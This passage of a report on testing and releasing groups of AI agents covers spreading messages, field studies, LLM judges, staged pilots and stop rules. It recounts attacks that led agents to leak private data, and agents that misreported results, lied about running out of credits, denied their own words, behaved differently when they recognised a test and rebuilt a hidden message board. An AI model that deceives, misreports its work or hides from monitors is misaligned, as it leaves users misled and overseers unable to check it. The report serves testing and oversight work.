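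Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so there was never more than about one copy circulating at a time. If each agent forwards a message to k others and a fraction q of recipients comply, the number of active copies is multiplied by kq at each step. With k = 2 and full compliance, one copy becomes 64 after six steps. With 60% compliance the factor is 1.2, so the message still spreads, but with 40% it is 0.8 and the message dies out.

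Microsoft Research writes that nobody could reproduce its attacks by testing agents in isolation. That is true of the loop and its total cost, but a tester can estimate q by sending the message to one agent at a time, which is much cheaper than running the whole network.

In another attack, the researchers got one agent to post a false claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence. One agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. The nudges make it hard to say how large the thread would have grown without them.

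Checking with others didn't always help. In a third attack, three fake auditors contacted an agent within eight seconds, and each named the other two as people who could confirm the audit. The agent replied with the names of five contacts and summaries of its private conversations with them.

### Ordinary instructions and protective norms

Attackers started all of this, so it doesn't meet the definition of an interaction failure. But an honest mistake could spread the same way, because the agents were doing things that users normally want, such as answering a colleague, passing on a message, joining a discussion and checking a claim with others.

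Kozobarich describes a failure in the AI Village that involved no attacker. The agents built a tool to check whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, the agents were telling people that the charity's teams were using it to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries.

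A developer could test for this kind of spread without an attack by planting an error, such as a meeting notice with the wrong date, and counting how many agents act on it before one checks the calendar.

Protective behavior spread through Microsoft's network too. One agent, with only a general instruction to protect its owner's data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy, which was among the most popular posts in the forum. Its phrases later turned up in other agents' replies when they turned down attacks that had once succeeded. Some new agents adopted the norms before facing any attack.

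Microsoft Research doesn't report a comparison with a similar network that never saw the manifesto, so the improvement may have had other causes, such as the agents' direct experience of the attacks. Because of the norms, an attack that fails in week three may still work on new agents, so the developer should try each attack on a fresh copy of the network, restored from the same saved state.

An agent's promise to change isn't enough evidence that a norm will last. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was probing their files. Mira announced that it would stop complying with such requests, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files.

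### Groups that avoid conflict by not sharing work

Agents can also settle into a habit that looks like good coordination. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each group ran for 12 hours on one of five Claude models. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository.

Anthropic measured how many pull requests, or proposed changes, the agents merged into the main version. Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a small share, especially when the groups were large. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but both closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Groups running newer models merged most of their pull requests.

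Anthropic's code-sharing score, a second measure, shows how some of the newer models did it. The score is close to 0 if an agent works almost entirely on its own files, and close to 1 if it mostly makes small additions to files that others wrote. It is the average share of each file that others wrote, weighted by the agent's own share. For example, if an agent wrote all of one file and a quarter of another, others wrote 0% of the first and 75% of the second, so the agent's score is (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 1.25 = 0.15.

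The typical agent running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview scored low. Groups running these models avoided conflicts mainly by rarely working on the same files. Only the Sonnet 5 groups both shared files and merged most of their changes.

Working in separate files isn't necessarily a bad idea, since human programmers divide work this way too. But a developer who looked only at the merge rate would have concluded that the newer models had solved the problem. The quality of the games would be a better guide, but all the games were poor, with confusing interfaces, and none ran at a playable speed. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one chief executive, made little difference. A better test would include at least one feature that agents can't build without changing each other's files.

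### What a field study can establish

*Agents of Chaos* was a deliberately uncontrolled study. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and lasting memory. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Shapira and colleagues write that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, so they were not trying to estimate failure rates.

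The researchers couldn't have calculated a rate because they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the setup let untrusted people talk to the agents, which OpenClaw advises against. The study therefore shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but it provides little evidence of how six agents would behave if left to themselves.

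The AI Village has run for much longer. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, its agents pursued 16 goals, each lasting 20 to 80 hours, over nine months. By the time Kozobarich wrote about it, 27 agents were running eight hours a day. They had real internet access, so the Village wasn't a sandbox. Kozobarich calls it "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment.

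AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares two charity fundraisers that AI agents ran a year apart. The newer models produced more impressive work, including a promotional video, but raised less money. However, by the second fundraiser, people could no longer join the agents' chat to help them, and an AI-run fundraiser had lost some of its novelty. Because these conditions changed along with the models, nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to the models.

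A sandbox trial can have the same weakness. Running 100 agents together for two weeks counts as only one episode, so even if no failure occurs, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 95%. Ten separate groups of ten agents without a failure would lower that upper limit to about 26%, but might not show how a message spreads among 100 agents. Long trials are therefore mainly useful for discovering failures, and reruns from a saved state can then measure how often each one recurs.

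### A marketplace with controls

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation by Microsoft researchers that gives up some realism in exchange for control. Agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

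Every purchase had a score:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If those items cost $20 on average, the value is $40, so an agent that finds them all for $18 gains $22 for its customer. The customer loses $18 if a required item is missing. Since the researchers know every price and menu, they can also calculate the best possible result for the whole market.

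The researchers could then change one thing at a time. Some models came close to the best possible result when agents received the three best-matching businesses. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models also strongly favored the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast responses over good ones. In a longer trial, businesses' agents might notice this and start sending quick offers before working out good ones. The marketplace experiments followed individual purchases, so they don't show whether this would happen.

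### Tracing an outcome back through the log

A message graph helps find where a failure began. It has a node for every message, memory entry and action, with arrows from what an agent had in its context to what it did next. The software that runs the sandbox should record these links, because an agent may rewrite a message before passing it on.

In Microsoft's trial, an attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should report back on that agent's setup. The first agent turned this into its own friendly questionnaire, and the second disclosed its owner's medical schedule and emergency contact. Because the first agent had reworded the request, a search for the attacker's words would not have connected the attack to the disclosure. The log also has to cover shared files, since Anderson describes agents that communicated through filenames.

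In this invented example, a billing agent wrongly refunds 200 customers:

| Day | Entry | What the agent had in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support agent asks whether a $40 charge might be a duplicate | One customer's complaint |
| 2 | Records agent saves "duplicate $40 charges" to a shared file | The support agent's question |
| 4 | Sales agent and website agent each report duplicate charges | The shared file |
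| 5 | Billing agent refunds 200 customers and cites two reports | Both reports |

The billing agent had two reports, but both came from the same complaint. A developer can find this by counting original sources instead of messages, which would also work on a forum thread with 299 comments. The day 2 entry is the likely cause of the refunds because it dropped the question mark. The developer can test this by restoring the state from before that entry, putting the question mark back and seeing whether the refunds still happen.

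The graph can also show how many other agents each agent passes a message to and how many steps the message travels. Microsoft Research recommends limiting the number of steps, and the sandbox can enforce such a limit if it tracks each message's origin.

Careful logs also help researchers catch their own mistakes. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that two agents relayed messages to each other for at least nine days. The revised version, which links to the raw logs, reports that the relay lasted about an hour before the agents ended it themselves.

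### Limits of language-model judges

A hundred agents that wake every five minutes take about 400,000 turns in two weeks, far more than people can read. Developers therefore use language models to look for harmful behavior, but false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. If 40 of those turns are harmful, and a model catches 36 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 4,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred of the turns it flags are harmful.

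Reading a random sample of the unflagged turns can also miss harmful ones. If people read 300 and find nothing, up to about 1% of the unflagged turns, or roughly 4,000, could still be harmful. Simple checks by ordinary software, such as whether money has moved or a file has disappeared, are better for anything they can cover.

Agents' false reports can also mislead a judge. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* reported deleting a secret email, but it had only wiped its local email program, and the message was still on the server. A judge that read only the conversation would probably have recorded a success, so a judge also needs access to the state of the system.

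Models in the AI Village have both doubted real evidence and seen evidence that wasn't there. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but the denial was so confident that others began to doubt the log. In the same game, a DeepSeek agent thought it saw a hidden message in code that was just badly indented.

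Anderson recommends judges from a different model family than the agents, because whatever misleads one copy of a model may affect the others. The developer can give the judge the whole chain from the message graph, since a judge that reads one agent's transcript at a time may see only harmless steps. In the refund example, every agent before the last did something fairly reasonable. The developer can also have people read every chain that ends in serious harm.

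## Deciding on release and watching for what the tests missed

A developer who has fixed every failure the tests revealed still has to decide whether to release the agents. The results apply to the particular agents, partners and conditions tested, and some of these will change after release. The decision depends on how well the results will hold after those changes, how small the first release can be, and how quickly someone can stop the agents if they fail.

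### When the agents or their surroundings change

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn that small changes to a group's members can greatly change how the group behaves. They count an agent with a reworded prompt or an extra tool as a different agent. One check is to reword the prompts without changing their meaning and run the group again. If the group behaves differently, the original results may hold only for the exact wording tested.

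A newer model also needs a new test, even if it is more capable. In the cat-and-dog game, where one agent can use a light to tell another which animal it has seen, agents with no agreed signal do best to accept a penalty and reveal the animal. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A small Qwen model nearly always revealed the animal, while one about 70 times larger turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. Telling GPT-5.2 in the prompt that its partner was a copy of itself also cut the share of games in which it revealed the animal from about 75% to 5%.

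A developer should repeat the main joint tests after any change to the model, prompt or tools. It also makes sense to repeat them on a schedule, because partners' models can change without notice.

Success in pairs may not carry over to larger groups. When Sinishaw and colleagues tested copies of the same model in two-player games, several models beat a baseline from game theory. Most fell below it in team games with three possible actions.

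Testing several group sizes can give some warning. Suppose each agent corrects 15% of a shared error every round without allowing for the others' corrections. With 10 agents, the error halves every round. Halving takes about three rounds with 12 agents and about 14 rounds with 13. With 14 agents, the error grows. A developer who only checked whether the error eventually disappeared would pass the groups of 10, 12 and 13. Measuring how long it took would show that the group was close to the size at which the error grows.

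The surroundings can change even if the agents don't. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many companies are competing for the same scarce slots and have adapted their strategies.

A developer can check for this by keeping the original test and regularly updating a second version with partners based on recent logs. If the agent passes the original test but fails the updated one, its surroundings have probably changed. If it now fails the original test too, something about the agent has changed, such as its model or the contents of its memory.

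### Agents that may recognize a test

A sandbox contains clues that it isn't real, such as invented names and accounts with no history. An agent that notices them may behave better than it would in live use. Reid and colleagues suggest changing only one line of the prompt between runs, telling the agent in some runs that this is an evaluation, in some that it is live use, and in others that nobody is monitoring.

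Suppose agents sabotage one another in 5% of runs labeled as an evaluation and 15% of runs labeled as live use. The 5% figure would then be a poor guide for deciding whether to release them. Having a good chance of detecting this difference takes about 140 runs with each label.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agents may have recognized the sandbox from other clues and ignored the label. The developer can also copy tasks from live use into the sandbox, replacing private details, and compare what the agents do in each setting. A single agent that recognizes the test can tell the others, so it is worth searching the logs for messages about being tested.

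None of this can prove that an agent has no hidden behavior. Reid and colleagues point out that no number of tests can rule out an ability the agent has a reason to hide.

### Partners the developer has never met

A maker of self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* uses this example to explain why agents need tests with held-out partners, which they never encountered in training. Developers can train agents in the test's environment as much as they like, but only the testers have access to the partners. Researchers in image recognition keep test photographs out of the training data for the same reason.

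Melting Pot included more than 80 such tests. It also had a mode that filled the environment with copies of one agent, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like that. Agents trained to maximize the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximize their own reward, so developers who test only their own team of agents could miss this weakness.

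The protocol tests only how agents handle new partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the assumption that the agents already know the environment. After release, the partners and the environment may both be new at once.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied the same idea to language-model agents. Twenty-five teams wrote the software around one small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends or decided whether to join a strike. Teams could practice on public scenarios, but the organizers scored the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners.

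The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been fitted too closely to them. The scores are a poor guide to current agents because the model was small and sometimes produced no meaningful output. But any developer could copy the design by having one team build partners that the agents' engineers never see.

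The best agents in the contest also played one another, which is a form of cross-play. In cross-play, the tester pairs agents that different teams developed separately, runs each pair twice, swapping the roles, and averages the two scores. Comparing this average with each agent's score when paired with a copy of itself shows how much its success depends on a familiar partner.

In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro scored well when paired with a copy of itself because both used the same signal. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by revealing the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so signaling earns more than 5 on average only if the partner has more than a 75% chance of reading the signal correctly. With an unknown partner and two equally sensible signals, that chance is about 50%.

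Agents' performance doesn't always collapse when they work with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, though this evidence is preliminary.

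Results can also vary widely between pairs of agents. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), they depended on both the partner and the layout of the environment. A developer should therefore report the worst pair's result as well as the average.

Mixing models may change how each one behaves. *Emergence World* (2026) describes simulated towns of ten agents that ran for up to 15 days. In a town of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, all ten survived and none committed assault, theft or arson. In a town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents, all ten died within four days. A town that mixed four models had three survivors, and some of its agents behaved differently from agents running the same model in single-model towns. Each town ran only once, so chance may explain much of this.

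A set of partners can lack variety even when its models come from several companies. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models from different companies share blind spots, and that mixed teams still amplified certain security flaws in code and passed on bias in hiring. Testers could add variety by including partners with different instructions and tools, a few simple rule-based programs, and some slow or uncooperative partners.

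### Who can test what

Reid and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. The setting determines which tests are possible.

| Setting | What a developer can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One organization runs every agent | The exact agents together, with their real tools and permissions | How conditions will differ after release |
| Several organizations share rules | Its own agents, plus the whole group if the rules provide for joint tests | How the other organizations' agents work inside |
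| Nobody governs the whole | Its own agents against simulated and hostile partners | Who the partners are and how many there will be |

It is easy to misjudge which setting applies. A company that runs every agent in its customer-service system is no longer in the first row if a customer sends an agent to deal with the company, because the system then includes an agent the company has never tested.

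When several organizations share rules, a developer can simulate the others' agents, for example with copies of its own. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than a joint test because the result depends on the developer's guesses about the other agents. Suppliers could instead agree that each will test its actual agent in a shared sandbox before release and after major changes.

In the open setting, it is safest to assume that any partner may be hostile. The developer can have people play hostile partners, and limit what its agents can do if an attack succeeds. The number of partners can also be misleading, because one owner may run many agents. A hundred agents that recommend the same supplier, for example, may all belong to that supplier. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people.

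### Who would run a shared test environment

A marketplace could run joint tests for the agents that trade on it, since it already sets the terms for taking part and has records of real trades. However, it earns money from those trades, so it may not want to publish results that would keep large sellers out. An industry body or a public agency would have less of a conflict of interest, but would need the marketplace's help to make the test environment realistic.

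Reid and colleagues cite the Scaling Trust program at ARIA, a British research funding agency, as one of several efforts to develop environments where agents compete and collaborate. Such an environment would need to let separate organizations register their agents, and to run long enough for slow failures to develop.

Whoever runs the environment should keep some partners and scenarios secret, as the organizers of the Concordia contest did, and replace them regularly. Otherwise companies will tune their agents to pass.

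### Widening a release in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing: simulation, a sandbox, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't match those of the stage before, the developer should find out why before going further.

The pilot can itself have several steps. Suppose a company plans to release 12 agents that share a calendar and a budget:

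| Step | Agents | What they can do | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Propose changes for a person to approve | 100 episodes, with results close to the sandbox's predictions |
| 2 | 4 | Make changes worth up to $100 that a person can undo | 300 episodes without a serious failure |
| 3 | 8 | The same | 300 more, with waiting and recovery times at most 20% longer than in step 2 |
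| 4 | 12 | The same | The same test against step 3 |
| 5 | 12 | Everything in the final design | Monitoring continues |

Each step changes either the number of agents or their permissions, so that if a failure appears, the company knows which change to reverse. Step 2 keeps the group small because approval by a person can hide coordination problems, for instance by slowing the agents enough that their actions never conflict. Three hundred episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, which is one reason to keep the changes small and reversible until the end.

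Before the pilot starts, the company should write down the conditions for moving forward and for going back a step. Otherwise, someone under pressure to release can easily find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

Suppose 2% of sandbox episodes failed. If 4 of the 100 pilot episodes in step 1 fail, the prediction may still be right, since a true rate of 2% would produce at least 4 failures in about one pilot in seven. If 7 fail, the prediction is probably wrong, because a 2% rate would produce at least 7 failures in only about one pilot in 250.

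Failures are rare, so it is more informative to compare things that occur in every episode, such as messages per task or the time agents spend waiting. If agents waited 2 minutes on average in the sandbox but wait 15 in the pilot, the sandbox left out something important, even if nothing has failed yet.

Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. A rate of 0.5% and a factor of 4 give an estimate of 2%. This doesn't work if the simulation had no failures, because the estimate would be zero with any factor. In that case, the developer could multiply the highest failure rate consistent with those runs. The factor is a judgment, so the pilot's results should replace it once there are enough of them.

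Some organizations never reach a pilot because their risk assessors want a complete list of what a system might do, which a general-purpose agent can't have. The usual answer is to narrow the agent's permissions until a list is possible. Reid and colleagues mention the alternative of treating the agent like an apprentice and letting evidence build up. They add that an agent can't be held to account as an apprentice can, so a named person should answer for each step.

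### Signals and stop rules

After release, software has to do most of the watching. These are possible starting points for a system like the one above:

| Signal | When to act | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per cycle | A price or budget rises by at least 10% in three cycles in a row | Return it to its last normal value and hold it there |
| Waiting time | An agent waits more than twice as long as the queue ahead of it should take | Free one resource and alert a person |
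| Repeated reversals | Two agents undo each other's change to the same item three times in an hour | Lock the item and ask the agents' users |
| Message hops | A request passes through more than five agents | Stop forwarding it and find its source |

The right limits depend on what is normal for the system, which the pilot can show. For a shared market, Reid and colleagues recommend a series of responses, starting with a limit on how often agents can act and ending with a pause for everyone. They also advise keeping the exact limits secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

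Every limit involves a trade between false alarms and late stops. Suppose software checks a price every hour, and in normal trading it rises by 10% or more in one hour out of ten, independently of other hours. In a real spiral, it rises by 26.8% every hour, the same growth per cycle as in the Amazon fly-book case. The rule stops the agents after k large rises in a row. If p is the chance of a large rise in a normal hour, the average time between false stops is

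(1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p)) hours.

The costs below assume one real spiral a year and refunds proportional to the price rise, with $10,000 refunded if the price has doubled by the time the spiral stops.

| Large rises before a stop | Average time between false stops | Price when a real spiral stops | Yearly cost if a false stop costs $500 | Yearly cost if a false stop costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
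| 2 | 4.6 days | 1.6 times the original | $45,900 | $165,400 |
| 3 | 46 days | 2.0 times | $14,300 | $26,200 |
| 4 | 463 days | 2.6 times | $16,200 | $17,400 |

Stopping after three large rises is cheapest if a false stop costs $500, and stopping after four is cheapest if it costs $2,000. The software can improve on both options by ignoring price rises that merely follow a higher wholesale price. Large rises might then occur in only one in 20 normal hours, so waiting for three in a row would cause a false stop about once a year, with no extra delay in a real spiral.

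Real price rises often come in clusters, for example before a holiday, so false stops would probably be more common than this calculation suggests. The rule would also never detect a spiral of 9% an hour, which would multiply the price almost eightfold in a day. The developer should therefore add a fixed upper limit on the price.

Counting forbidden actions can miss other kinds of harm. In *Emergence World*, the Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases there, agents told others they had run out of credits and needed help, when the records showed they had some left. A language model that searched for deception also raised many false alarms. The records confirmed only 12 of the 28 cases it flagged in the mixed town, so a model's warning should prompt a person to check rather than trigger an automatic stop.

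### When stopping does harm

Stopping agents can leave work half done. Suppose each of 20 agents spends 5% of its time between paying for an order and confirming it. If someone stops them all at a random moment, there is a 64% chance that at least one customer has paid for an order that doesn't exist. The software should let an agent finish or reverse a step like this before stopping, unless the step is doing the damage.

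A stopped agent may also hold a lock that the other agents need, which blocks them. Some agents may be keeping the system stable. When many trading programs paused in the 2010 Flash Crash, some stocks had almost no buyers left. A developer should test in the sandbox what happens when each agent stops, and in some cases replace a stopped agent with a simple fixed rule, such as holding prices at yesterday's level.

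If someone shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop order on to each of them and giving each one a time limit in case the order never arrives.

Changing an agent's permissions can also fail to stop it. In an example from the same study, a buyer's agent has permission to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checks the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. Checking again just before the purchase would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would give the buyer time to cancel.

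Restarting has its own risks. The agents should resume a few at a time, so that they don't all make the same requests at once. The cause of the failure may also still be there, so the developer should find out what went wrong before restarting them. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the hidden message board that its agents were using without noticing that it existed, and the agents eventually set it up again.

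Stopping is hardest when a failure spreads across several companies' systems. No single company can halt all of them, and Reid and colleagues point out that it is unclear who would be legally protected if a stop interrupted other people's business. Companies that share rules can agree in advance on who can order a stop, how others will confirm that it is genuine, and what happens to unfinished trades. They should also rehearse a stop, because a contact list unused for a year may be out of date.

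### What laboratories and governments do now

AI companies publish little about how they test groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson found few multi-agent evaluations in system cards, and those contained little information about deadlock, conflicting instructions, or how a company would decide that a large group was safe to release. Companies may also run tests they don't publish.

Monitoring has a similar gap. As far as Anderson knows, every current monitoring system examines one agent's actions at a time, so it can miss a harmful task that several agents have split into harmless-looking parts. Anderson also thinks Anthropic's August 2026 risk report underestimates the chance that many agents will go wrong in the same way at once, though the report acknowledges that agents can become misaligned in particular situations.

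Some governments have begun to give advice. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says traditional tests of single agents don't capture the risks of agents working together. It supports testing in stages, from controlled simulations to monitored pilots. It also funded the 2026 study, which makes no policy recommendations and leaves each organization to choose its own safeguards.

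That study lists guidance from Singapore's government and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries as advice on governing single agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that governing groups of agents still requires new standards and methods.

Public databases of AI failures mostly contain incidents that have already done visible harm, and companies tend not to publish the failures they catch internally. A company that published its near misses, along with how long its agents had run without one, would give other developers a better idea of where to set their limits.
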